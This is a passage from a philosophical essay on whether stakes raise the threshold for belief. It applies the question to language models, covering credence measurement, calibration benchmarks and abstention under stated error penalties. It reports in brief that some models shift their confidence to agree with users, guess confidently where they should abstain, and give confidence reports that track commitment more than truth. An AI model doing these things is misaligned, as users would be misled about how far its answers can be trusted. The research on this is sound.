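If Gao is right about how people respond to stakes, their response can cost them money. Suppose Hannah pays 95 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the bank is open on Saturday. She then remembers the mortgage, her credence drops to 0.81, and she sells the bet for 81 cents. She loses 14 cents whether or not the bank opens. Gao discusses an argument of this kind by Rubin and concedes that such changes in credence violate the standard rules of rationality.

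Lowering credence can also make people too cautious, because the possible loss from error then counts twice. Suppose Hannah would lose 5 by queueing and 60 by finding the bank closed on Saturday. At a credence of 0.95 that it will be open, coming back on Saturday has an expected loss of 3, so she should drive home. If the prospect of losing 60 lowers her credence to 0.81, the expected loss becomes 11.4, and she joins the queue.

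Gao replies that the theory describes what people do, and that their behaviour may still be rational given their limited time and attention. Losing confidence when a mistake would be serious keeps them looking for more evidence. This is a good defence when Hannah could ring the bank and ask, but it doesn't help if her only options are to queue or drive home.

Gao also suggests that people could give evidence less weight when they need to be cautious, then update their credences in the usual way. Suppose that Hannah starts from even odds and that her memory of a Saturday visit normally multiplies the odds by 19, giving her a credence of 0.95. If she gave the memory half its normal weight, she would multiply the odds by the square root of 19 instead, and her credence would be 0.81. Her credences about the bank could still add up to 1, even though the weight she gave the memory depended on the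 mortgage.

### Practical reasons to suspend judgment

Quanbeck and Worsnip begin with two football fans, Liam and Noel, who have built a statistical model together. It gives Manchester City a 0.9 probability of beating Norwich City, and both have that credence. Liam, who is more willing to risk error, believes City will win, while Noel suspends judgment. Quanbeck and Worsnip think neither is making a mistake, because there is no single correct way to weigh believing truths against avoiding errors. In terms of the error penalty, Liam might treat a false belief as four times as bad as a true one is good, which gives a threshold of 0.8, while Noel might treat it as 19 times as bad, which gives 0.95.

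Either fan could reasonably have had the other's attitude to risk. Quanbeck and Worsnip infer that the same evidence can permit a single person either to believe or to suspend judgment. They therefore distinguish the level of evidence at which belief is permissible from the higher level at which it is required. A person can have her own threshold for believing between these levels, and practical considerations can determine where she ought to set it.

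Suppose that belief is permissible from a credence of 0.85 and required from 0.99, and that Hannah's credence that the bank will be open is 0.95. In the low-stakes case, she may set her threshold at 0.9 and believe that the bank will be open, or set it at 0.97 and suspend judgment. In the high-stakes case, she ought to set it above 0.95 and suspend judgment. If she believes anyway, she makes a practical mistake, but her belief is as well justified as it was in the low-stakes case. On this view, the stakes affect where Hannah should set her own threshold, but not the two fixed levels that determine whether her belief is justified.

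One objection is that people can't believe or suspend judgment for practical reasons. Nobody could believe that 2 + 2 = 5 just because someone offered a million dollars for it. Quanbeck and Worsnip reply that the evidence in this example rules the belief out. When the evidence allows either belief or suspended judgment, people do seem to have a choice. A woman whose husband is a recovering alcoholic might smell wine on his sleeve and decide to leave open whether he has been drinking.

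A harder case is one where the stakes call for caution even though the evidence requires belief. Suppose Hannah reads the opening hours on the door and her credence rises to 0.992. By the figures above, the evidence now requires her to believe that the bank will be open. But she should come back on Saturday only if her credence is above 0.995, so she still ought to queue. If she shouldn't believe what she can't safely rely on, she has to violate either an epistemic requirement or a practical one.

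Quanbeck and Worsnip don't rule out such conflicts, but they doubt that critics have produced one that makes their view implausible. They also mention that some philosophers deny that evidence can ever require belief. Their view also lets them avoid the conflict by saying that Hannah may believe the claim without relying on it. But then the stakes change what she should rely on, as Jackson holds, and no longer determine whether she should believe the claim.

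Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, also thinks that the stakes provide practical reasons, but her explanation doesn't require the evidence to permit two attitudes. She distinguishes reasons that concern whether an attitude fits its object from reasons that concern only whether the attitude would be good to have. A boss's intelligence is a reason of the first kind for admiring her, and the prospect of a promotion is a reason of the second kind. Likewise, fear of a bear is fitting because the bear is dangerous, while the fact that it attacks frightened people only makes fear bad to feel.

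Leary argues that the threat of foreclosure makes it risky for Hannah to believe that the bank will be open, but doesn't affect whether the belief is fitting. The evidence justifies the belief equally well whether or not her house is at risk. According to Leary, the intuition that she shouldn't hold the belief when the stakes are high is correct about what she ought to believe practically, or all things considered, but defenders of encroachment mistake it for a judgment about epistemic justification. Leary supports this by arguing that admiration and fearlessness can be risky in exactly the same way as Hannah's belief, and that those risks provide only practical reasons.

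Schroeder argues that reasons other than evidence can bear on whether a belief is fitting. Suppose a patient has had several skin biopsies, all of them benign, and will get the results of another tomorrow. She has a reason to withhold judgment today, although the timing of the results says nothing about whether she has cancer. If reasons of this kind can affect epistemic justification, perhaps the stakes can too. Leary replies that someone expecting a delivery of paper towels she doesn't urgently need can have the same reason to wait for news, so the reason doesn't come from the seriousness of cancer. The biopsy example therefore doesn't show that the stakes affect justification, although another argument might.

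Leary's explanation doesn't depend on there being practical reasons for belief. A philosopher who rejects such reasons can say that the mortgage gives Hannah a reason to want to be rid of the belief, and still agree with Leary that it leaves the belief's justification unchanged. It is hard to choose between Leary and her opponents using intuitions about the bank case. Quanbeck and Worsnip say they may feel that someone in such a case ought not to believe, but they can't tell by intuition whether that "ought" is epistemic.

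### Loose speech and certainty

On Sarah Moss's account, stakes change how strictly people use the word "believes", which she compares with "full". Strictly, a glass is full only if it can hold no more, but people call a nearly full glass full when the gap doesn't matter. Similarly, Hannah strictly has to be certain that the bank will be open to believe it fully, but a credence of 0.95 is close enough on an ordinary Friday. When her house is at risk, the missing 5% matters, and it is no longer right to say that she believes it, even though her state of mind is the same.

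The comparison also applies to the preface paradox. If 100 glasses are each 99% full, we can call any one of them full, but together they are a whole glass short. Similarly, an author may be close enough to certain that each claim in her book is true without being close to certain that they are all true.

Everyday speech is a problem for this view. Dorst's example of the man with 480 of the 1,000 lottery tickets suggests that people will say "I think Steve will win" at a credence of 0.48, whereas nobody calls a half-empty glass full. A defender can answer that "I think" often expresses something weaker than full belief. It is also unclear whose purposes determine how strict the standard for belief should be. A neighbour with nothing at stake could reasonably say that Hannah believes the bank will be open, even though Hannah declines to say so. But he would probably adopt her stricter standard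 if he were trying to explain why she is queueing.

Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco also connect belief with certainty, but they make certainty relative to context. Suppose that all of Hannah's doubt comes from the possibility that the bank has changed its hours. On an ordinary Friday, she doesn't take this possibility seriously. The bank is open in every possibility she considers, so her credence is 1 and she believes it will be open. When the mortgage is at stake, she considers a change of hours, so her credence falls to 0.95 and she no longer believes the bank will be open.

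Within a single context, this view avoids the problems with conjunction, as any view with a threshold of 1 does. Jackson allows that it may also explain how beliefs simplify reasoning, because a person who is certain doesn't consider the possibility of error. But Hannah still gains and loses her belief without any new evidence about the bank.

A credence of 1 also seems to commit Hannah to betting her house against a penny that the bank is open. Defenders reply that being offered the bet would make her take seriously the possibility that the bank has changed its hours, which would put her in a new context. This answers the objection but makes the theory hard to test, because asking Hannah how sure she is may have the same effect. She might answer "95%" even if her credence was 1 until she heard the question.

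### What measurements could show

Suppose an experimenter holds the evidence fixed, raises the stakes, and measures three things: the credence people report, whether they will flatly assert the claim, and whether they will act on it. The table shows what each theory predicts, with two threshold views for comparison. The predictions depend on the assumption that people flatly assert only what they believe and are prepared to rely on. Quanbeck and Worsnip, like Leary, mainly discuss what people ought to believe, so the rows for their theories describe someone who responds as she should.

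| Theory | Reported credence | Willingness to assert | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off, with costs weighed separately | Same | Same, unless a listener might rely on it | Falls |
| Stake-sensitive threshold | Same | Falls | Falls |
| Ross and Schroeder | Same | Falls once the risk is salient | Falls once the risk is salient |
| Jackson | Same | Falls | Falls |
| Gao | Falls | Falls | Falls, sometimes more than the costs justify |
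| Quanbeck and Worsnip | Same | Falls if she suspends judgment | Falls |
| Leary | Same | Falls if she withholds belief | Falls |
| Moss | Same | Falls as speech becomes stricter | Falls |
| Clarke and Greco | Falls from 1, unless the question itself raises doubts | Falls | Falls |

Willingness to act is the least informative of the three, because under every theory it falls when the stakes rise. It helps distinguish the theories only when the costs are moderate. For example, if Hannah would lose 60 by finding the bank closed, she should still drive home at her original credence of 0.95, so queueing would be evidence that her credence had fallen.

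Unlike the other theories, Gao's and Clarke and Greco's both predict that people will report different credences when the stakes differ. An experimenter could tell these two apart by first asking everyone to consider that the bank may have changed its hours. On Clarke and Greco's view, people with little at stake would then take that possibility as seriously as people with a lot at stake, so most of the difference in credence should disappear. On Gao's view, a difference should remain.

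The other theories are much harder to separate. If Hannah's credence stays at 0.95 and she stops asserting that the bank will be open, her threshold may have risen, or she may still believe it but no longer rely on that belief. Asking her "Do you still believe it?" may not settle which is true. On Jackson's view she could say yes, and if her threshold is stake-sensitive, she should say no. But she might refuse to say yes even if she still believes it, because her wife would take it as advice to go home.

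Jackson can agree with Ross and Schroeder about everything Hannah thinks, says and does, so no measurement of this kind could settle their disagreement over whether her occurrent belief is justified. The same is true of Leary and the defenders of encroachment, who disagree over whether her mistake would be epistemic. Moss's account and the stake-sensitive threshold also predict the same credence and the same use of the word "believes", so such a measurement could not decide between them either.

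Experimenters can state the stakes in a prompt and take the same three measurements from a language model. If the assistant reported 93% to both users but gave a plain answer only to the quiz writer, that would be evidence against Gao's account of its behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant still believed the claim.

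## Where an AI system's credence would come from

Every calculation so far has assumed that the assistant's credence is 93%. To apply a fixed or stake-sensitive threshold to a real language model, we first have to get a credence from the model. Researchers do this in five main ways, which can give different numbers for the same claim.

### Five candidate numbers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. To produce an answer, software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

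| Method | What the experimenter does | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | How likely the model was to produce that exact wording |
| Probability of "true" | Presents the claim and reads off the probability that the next token is "True" or "Yes" | How far the model leans towards agreeing when asked in those words |
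| Stated percentage | Asks the model how confident it is | The figure the model writes |
| Agreement | Asks the same question many times | How often the model gives the same answer |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations | Whether those activations look more like the ones for true claims or for false ones |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that answer probability, unlike a stated percentage, is available without asking the model for it. But it falls as answers get longer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.12. Researchers often correct for this by taking the nth root for an answer of n tokens, which here gives 0.9. The correction doesn't help when a claim has several natural wordings, such as "it contains no aspirin" and "it's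 aspirin-free", because the claim's probability is split among them.

Researchers can ask any model, including commercial ones whose developers hide the token probabilities, to state its confidence as a percentage. But the model generates that percentage as text, through random sampling. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that a model that writes "95%" might have written "90%" if the sampling had gone differently, so a single report can't be a direct reading of its credence.

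Repeating the question gets round this. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the experimenter infers a confidence of about 95%. But the spread of answers also depends on a setting called temperature. The model gives each token k a raw score x_k, and software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose the assistant has two possible answers, and "no aspirin" scores 2.6 higher than "aspirin". At T = 1, the probability of "no aspirin" is 0.93. It rises to 0.99 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.79 at T = 2. With a cut-off of 0.9, the user could therefore remove the assistant's belief by changing a setting, although nothing the model has learned about the medicine would be different.

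Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, without excluding any tokens. That removes the distortion, but for one-token answers, an answer's frequency over many trials then approaches the token's probability, so measuring agreement between trials is a slow way to estimate that probability.

Probes avoid the lottery. They can use a model's activations to predict better than chance whether claims are true, so the activations contain some information about truth. Keeling and Street warn that this doesn't show that the activations are belief-like. If a model happened to desire true claims more strongly than false ones, a probe could pick out the true claims by detecting the strength of the desires.

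### From tokens to propositions

A credence is about a proposition, which many different sentences can express, but a token probability is only about a word. Deriving credences from token probabilities therefore requires what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle, and they try out several.

Suppose someone asks the assistant whether the medicine is free of aspirin, and the next-token probabilities are:

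| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "Sure", "Correct" and other ways of agreeing | 0.10 |
| "No" and other ways of disagreeing | 0.05 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.13 |

Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.60, which is too low because "Sure" also expresses agreement. Counting every way of agreeing gives 0.70. This is still too low, because some of the remaining probability belongs to tokens that don't address the question. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a model's credence as the probability of assent divided by the probability of assent or dissent. Here that is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. With a cut-off of 0.9, the assistant believes the claim on this definition but not on the other two.

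Keeling and Street reject the same ratio because it ignores "Probably", which also answers the question. Including it would mean combining the 0.12 with the degree of confidence that "probably" expresses, and they see no obvious way to do that. Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out on purpose because they want to ask whether a model's hedges match its credence, and the two wouldn't be independent if the hedges helped determine the credence. This is a good reason for someone studying hedges, but it doesn't show that 0.93 is the right number for the assistant.

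Wording is also a problem, because models can give different probabilities for "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and there is no reason to treat either one as the correct question.

Even a perfect bridge principle from credence to belief would start from a number that was originally an estimate of how text continues. If most of the web pages in the training data repeat an old mistake about a medicine, a model can give the mistaken word a high probability and still be doing what it was trained to do.

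### Keeling and Street's three claims

Researchers write freely about how confident models are, and Keeling and Street argue that these researchers mean it literally. "Confidence" can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because researchers attribute to models confidence in claims about films and medicines as well as about which word comes next. Researchers also seem to want more than a useful, well-calibrated number, since many say they want models to be honest about their internal states, and some worry that a model might only imitate a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model could have a real credence that differs from the one it reports.

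Keeling and Street next argue that such credences may well exist, though the evidence is inconclusive. They understand a credence as a mental state that, together with what an agent wants, explains what it does. A model's own reports are weak evidence of such a state because developers train models to mimic people, who often talk about their confidence. Looking for behavior that credences would explain is more promising. A model that finds its way around a simulated space using text commands, and can then describe the layout, may have degrees of confidence about where things are. It may instead be relying on statistical patterns in language. Smolin and Wilder later found that one number per case predicts many of a capable model's answers, which strengthens the evidence for credences because the number helps explain those answers.

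Finally, they argue that even if models have credences, researchers' statements about those credences could be generally false, because nobody has shown that the methods used to measure credences track them. Different measures of a model's confidence also often disagree. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated percentages, or the reverse. This disagreement weakens a possible reply, that people used thermometers successfully long before anyone could explain heat, since people trusted thermometers partly because they agreed with each other.

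How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. A well-calibrated number is enough to determine when Chow's classifier for handwritten digits should pass an envelope to a clerk, or when an assistant should answer or abstain. But someone who wants to know whether the assistant believes that the medicine contains no aspirin needs the number to be the assistant's credence.

### Which models ought to be coherent

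Dorst derives a belief threshold by assuming that credences obey the laws of probability. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a language model is at fault if it breaks those laws, and conclude that the answer depends on how its developers trained it.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that belief aims at truth. Someone who believes she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake if she isn't, while someone who only imagines it has not. A model that has only learned to predict text succeeds when it predicts the text well, and the text is full of contradictions. An internal state that helps it predict a popular falsehood is therefore working properly. Hofweber and colleagues are willing to grant that such states represent the world, but they deny that the states are beliefs and so see no reason why they should be consistent.

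Developers usually train models further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth becomes one of the aims of the model's internal states, and those states can become beliefs. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might also give its states this aim. Contradictory beliefs are then a defect, and so are credences that break the laws of probability, since by the usual accuracy argument some other set of credences would be closer to the truth whatever the facts turned out to be.

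Hofweber and colleagues mention an objection to their own argument, that raters reward what they believe to be true. Research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense provides some evidence that this matters, since it suggests that training on human ratings can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user. If developers have selected a state because it pleases people, it is less closely tied to truth than the argument requires.

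It is also hard to tell how rational a given model is. If a model tuned for truthfulness contradicts itself, it may be incoherent, or it may be accurately reproducing incoherent text. Hofweber and colleagues think that telling these apart would require training models from scratch on text whose consistency the experimenter controls. They add that their definition of credence covers only what a model reveals when asked, so it would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

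### Confidence and commitment

A stated percentage is supposed to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by separating the report from a later decision. A model first answered a question. In a separate step, it rated how likely its answer was to be correct, mostly on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model was not told until after this rating that it could either send the answer to a user or abstain.

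Kumaran tested four models that answered without reasoning first (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Kumaran compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to the option it chose. Before the comparison, Kumaran used separate questions to adjust these probabilities so that they were better calibrated.

The study scores each measure by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. A second AUROC shows how well the same measure separates the answers the model later sent from those it withheld.

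Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ten-step ratings. The ratings predicted the model's decision better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13, compared with about 0.02 for token probabilities. Four reasoning models, which work through a question in writing before answering, showed the same pattern. The ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 0.16.

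A threshold rule could produce this gap by itself. If a model sends an answer whenever its confidence exceeds some threshold, its confidence will predict its decisions better than it predicts correctness, even if the confidence is purely an estimate of whether the answer is correct. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from the ten-step ratings everything that a linear model could predict from the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but scored 0.49 for correctness. This check assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about the answer. The assumption is reasonable for the first four models but weaker for the reasoning models, whose ratings often predicted correctness better than the token probabilities did.

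Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before it saw the prompt about sending or abstaining. One probe predicted whether the model would later send or abstain with a score of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was right with a score of only 0.66. Adding a pattern of activity specific to low stated confidence made the model abstain more often, so the link between that activity and abstaining is at least partly causal.

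This is a problem for a user who wants to know whether to trust an answer. Its implications for credence are less clear. If credences are states that explain behaviour, as Keeling and Street assume, then a number that predicts behaviour well is a good candidate for a credence. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of the truth can still count as confidence. But a credence should influence action by estimating how likely something is to be true, and part of the stated number seems to be related to behaviour in some other way. A developer who compares the number with a threshold is partly checking whether the model was already likely to answer.

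### How well calibrated are current models?

The companies that build these models publish little about their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI did publish some for GPT-4, and they showed that training on human ratings had made calibration worse. So the kind of training that, according to Hofweber and colleagues, gives a model beliefs can also make its token probabilities a worse guide to whether it is right.

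Some of the best published results for 2026 are in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. It also reports the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence.

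| | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

An average gap of seven points is small enough for many uses. But a quarter of the questions concern facts that a model could hardly have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that recognises such a question can safely output 25%.

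The same models look far worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale AI measures calibration error on this test as the root-mean-square gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. The wiki entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists errors of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude answered about 34% of the questions correctly, so if it had stated the same confidence every time, that confidence would have been about 80%. Mistakes in the test may explain some of the gap, since an independent review suggested that around 30% of its chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

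Calibration can also vary by subject within one model. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence after answering was off by an average of 0.077 on trivia and 0.472 on logic puzzles. For GPT-5.4, the errors were 0.194 and 0.286. A threshold that works for trivia could fail for logic puzzles, even with the same model and stakes.

When the stakes are high, what matters most is calibration near the top of the scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an average error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 when they filled gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, however, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 and Gemini's was still 0.12. GPT-5.2 is the safer of the two with a strict threshold, though their averages are the same. (The newest models in these calibration tests date from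 around March 2026, and later ones may do better or worse.)

### When the stated confidence is too high

Suppose a system states a confidence of 0.95 for every answer but is right only 80% of the time. If the error penalty λ is 9, the threshold is 0.9, so the system answers every question. If its stated confidence were accurate, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or +0.50 points a question. It actually averages 0.80 − 0.20 × 9, or −1.00, whereas abstaining would score 0.

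Raising the threshold above 0.95 stops the losses, but only because the system no longer answers anything. To do better, its confidence has to vary from question to question, and the variation has to carry information. Suppose it states 0.98 for half its answers and 0.92 for the other half, and is still right 80% of the time overall. The developer raises the threshold to 0.97, so that it answers only the first half. The result depends on how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones:

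| Ranking | Right when it states 0.98 | Right when it states 0.92 | AUROC | Points per answer, threshold 0.9 | Points per answer, threshold 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 65% | 0.73 | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| Weak | 85% | 75% | 0.58 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| None | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With no ranking, the stricter threshold halves the total loss because the system gives half as many answers, but each remaining answer has the same expected loss as before. Tossing a coin to decide when to abstain would work equally well. With a weak ranking, the remaining answers are better but still not worth giving. Only with the good ranking are the remaining answers right more than 90% of the time, as λ = 9 requires.

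A developer can also correct the overconfidence if the ranking is good. A developer who knows the true rates can relabel 0.98 as 0.95 and 0.92 as 0.65, and the original threshold of 0.9 then gives the right decisions. If there is no ranking, relabelling turns every confidence into 0.80, so the system always abstains.

Real models cover the whole range in the table. The ten-step ratings of the four non-reasoning models Kumaran tested had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 for correctness. In Kale's tests in English, confidence stated after answering had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.79. How much a weak ranking lowers the average score depends on the stakes. At λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and all three versions of the system answer everything and average +0.60. The differences between their rankings start to matter when errors are heavily penalized, which is also when a stake-sensitive threshold relies most on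 the ranking.

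## Whether language models answer differently when the stakes are stated

A stake-sensitive threshold helps only if a system's decisions follow it. Experimenters test whether a language model's decisions do this by stating the stakes in the prompt. They tell the model how many points it will get for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, ask a set of questions, and then ask them again with a larger penalty for errors.

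With an error penalty of λ, the model should answer if its credence is above λ/(1 + λ). Suppose its credences in its answers to five questions are 0.97, 0.92, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The table shows how many of the five it would answer under three rules:

| Error penalty λ | Threshold λ/(1 + λ) | Stake-sensitive threshold | Fixed cut-off of 0.91 | Always answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
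| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If a model's abstention rate stays flat as λ rises, the model isn't using a stake-sensitive threshold, unless its confidence in every answer exceeds even the highest threshold. If the rate rises, it may still rise by too little. A simple check is to compare the model's score with 0, the score it would get by abstaining every time.

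### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The error penalty is 0, so the threshold is 0 and every guess is worth making. Most tests that developers use to compare models are scored this way. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

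Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to show how much the scoring matters. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. By accuracy alone o4-mini is better, but with an error penalty of 1 it would average −0.56 points a question, compared with −0.05 for GPT-5-mini.

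The proposed remedy, called an open rubric, states the scoring rule alongside the question. When the prompt said that only right answers earned credit, so the model should make its best guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been skipping questions it would have got wrong. At least one model can therefore change how often it abstains a great deal when the prompt says errors carry no penalty. This result doesn't show whether models also become more careful when errors are heavily penalized.

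### Raising the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested this on four leading models of late 2025, again with SimpleQA. Their prompts gave partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors. With 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, so this scoring is equivalent to an error penalty of 3.

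The experimenters used thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the models abstained more at each higher threshold in all cases but one. The table gives average scores on the penalty scale. For the middle column, the experimenters didn't mention the scoring in the prompt, and they applied the penalty afterwards.

| | No penalty, stated | λ = 1, not stated | λ = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
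| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating a penalty of 1 helped all four models. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, the models became more cautious, but all four still scored below 0, so they would have done better by never answering. At the 0.75 threshold, where λ = 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right.

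Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models barely responded to the stated stakes. Their test, RiskEval, gave ten models 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 128 school maths problems from GSM8K, and all the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The prompt stated the scoring and asked for either an answer with a confidence level or the word "ABSTAIN". The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100, which moves the confidence threshold for answering from 0.09 to 0.99. The models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose, and their average stated confidence barely changed. A second prompt, which told them to abstain if their confidence was too low, made hardly any difference.

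Extreme confidence can't explain this. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 0.51, while the threshold was at least 0.91. Its decisions matched what the rule prescribed for its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

An earlier experiment found a response, but a small one. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and used four main pairs of payoffs, with 0 for refusing to answer:

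| Right answer | Wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 0.89 | −5.75 |
| +1 | −4 | 0.80 | −2.75 |
| +4 | −1 | 0.20 | +0.25 |
| +8 | −1 | 0.11 | +1.25 |

In the last two settings, a model should answer every question, since even a blind guess gains points on average. Wu and colleagues tested six models from the GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 families on medical licensing questions (MedQA), a broad set of academic questions (MMLU) and GPQA.

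The results were clearest for two extreme payoffs. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, answering could not raise a model's score, but models refused only 6 to 42% of GPQA questions. When a wrong answer carried no penalty, they still refused some questions. Poor calibration can't explain these mistakes, because the best choice was the same at every level of confidence.

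### Answering, estimating and deciding

A model that has been told the payoffs must still find an answer, estimate how likely it is to be right, and decide whether giving it is worth the risk. Wu and colleagues tested the third step alone by replacing the questions with a game of pure chance, worded in 100 different ways. When they could lose a point but gain nothing, the models now refused 93 to 99% of the time, so they could reason about risk when that was their only task.

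Wu and colleagues then gave the model a separate prompt for each step, passing the output of one on to the next. These are the average scores of the six models when a wrong answer cost 8 points (a perfect score is 1, and refusing everything scores 0):

| | Payoffs not stated | Payoffs stated | Three separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| MMLU | −0.41 | −0.36 | +0.01 |
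| GPQA | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |

Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. Two reasoning models also needed the separate prompts, which raised o3-mini's score on GPQA from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

The separate prompts helped partly because models were much more likely to calculate an expected value. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected value of answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 8, or +0.55. One sampled output included this calculation and chose to answer. Another, with the same confidence and payoffs, included no calculation and wrongly concluded that the potential loss outweighed the gain.

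The separate prompts slightly lowered scores when the penalty for errors was small. With 8 points for a right answer and 1 lost for a wrong one, the average score on GPQA fell from 0.41 to 0.36, because models still refused questions they should have guessed. Wu and colleagues suggest removing the option to refuse in such cases, which works only if somebody already knows that the stakes are low.

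Wang and colleagues separated deciding from estimating in another way. They took each model's stated confidence and worked out what it would have scored if it had followed the optimal rule. Their scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ. For a model that answers everything, this is just its accuracy minus the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, the results for five of the ten models were:

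| | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.76 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 0.94 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

The rule raised every model's score, but none scored above 0, the score for always abstaining. GPT-5-nano came close mainly because its stated confidence was so low that the rule made it abstain from almost everything. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence was so high that the rule let it give many wrong answers.

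On GPQA Diamond, where the models were better calibrated, the rule brought three of them above 0, by no more than 0.007. On the school maths problems, the models made so few mistakes that the rule could add little. GPT-5-nano lost a few points there because it was underconfident, so the rule made it withhold right answers.

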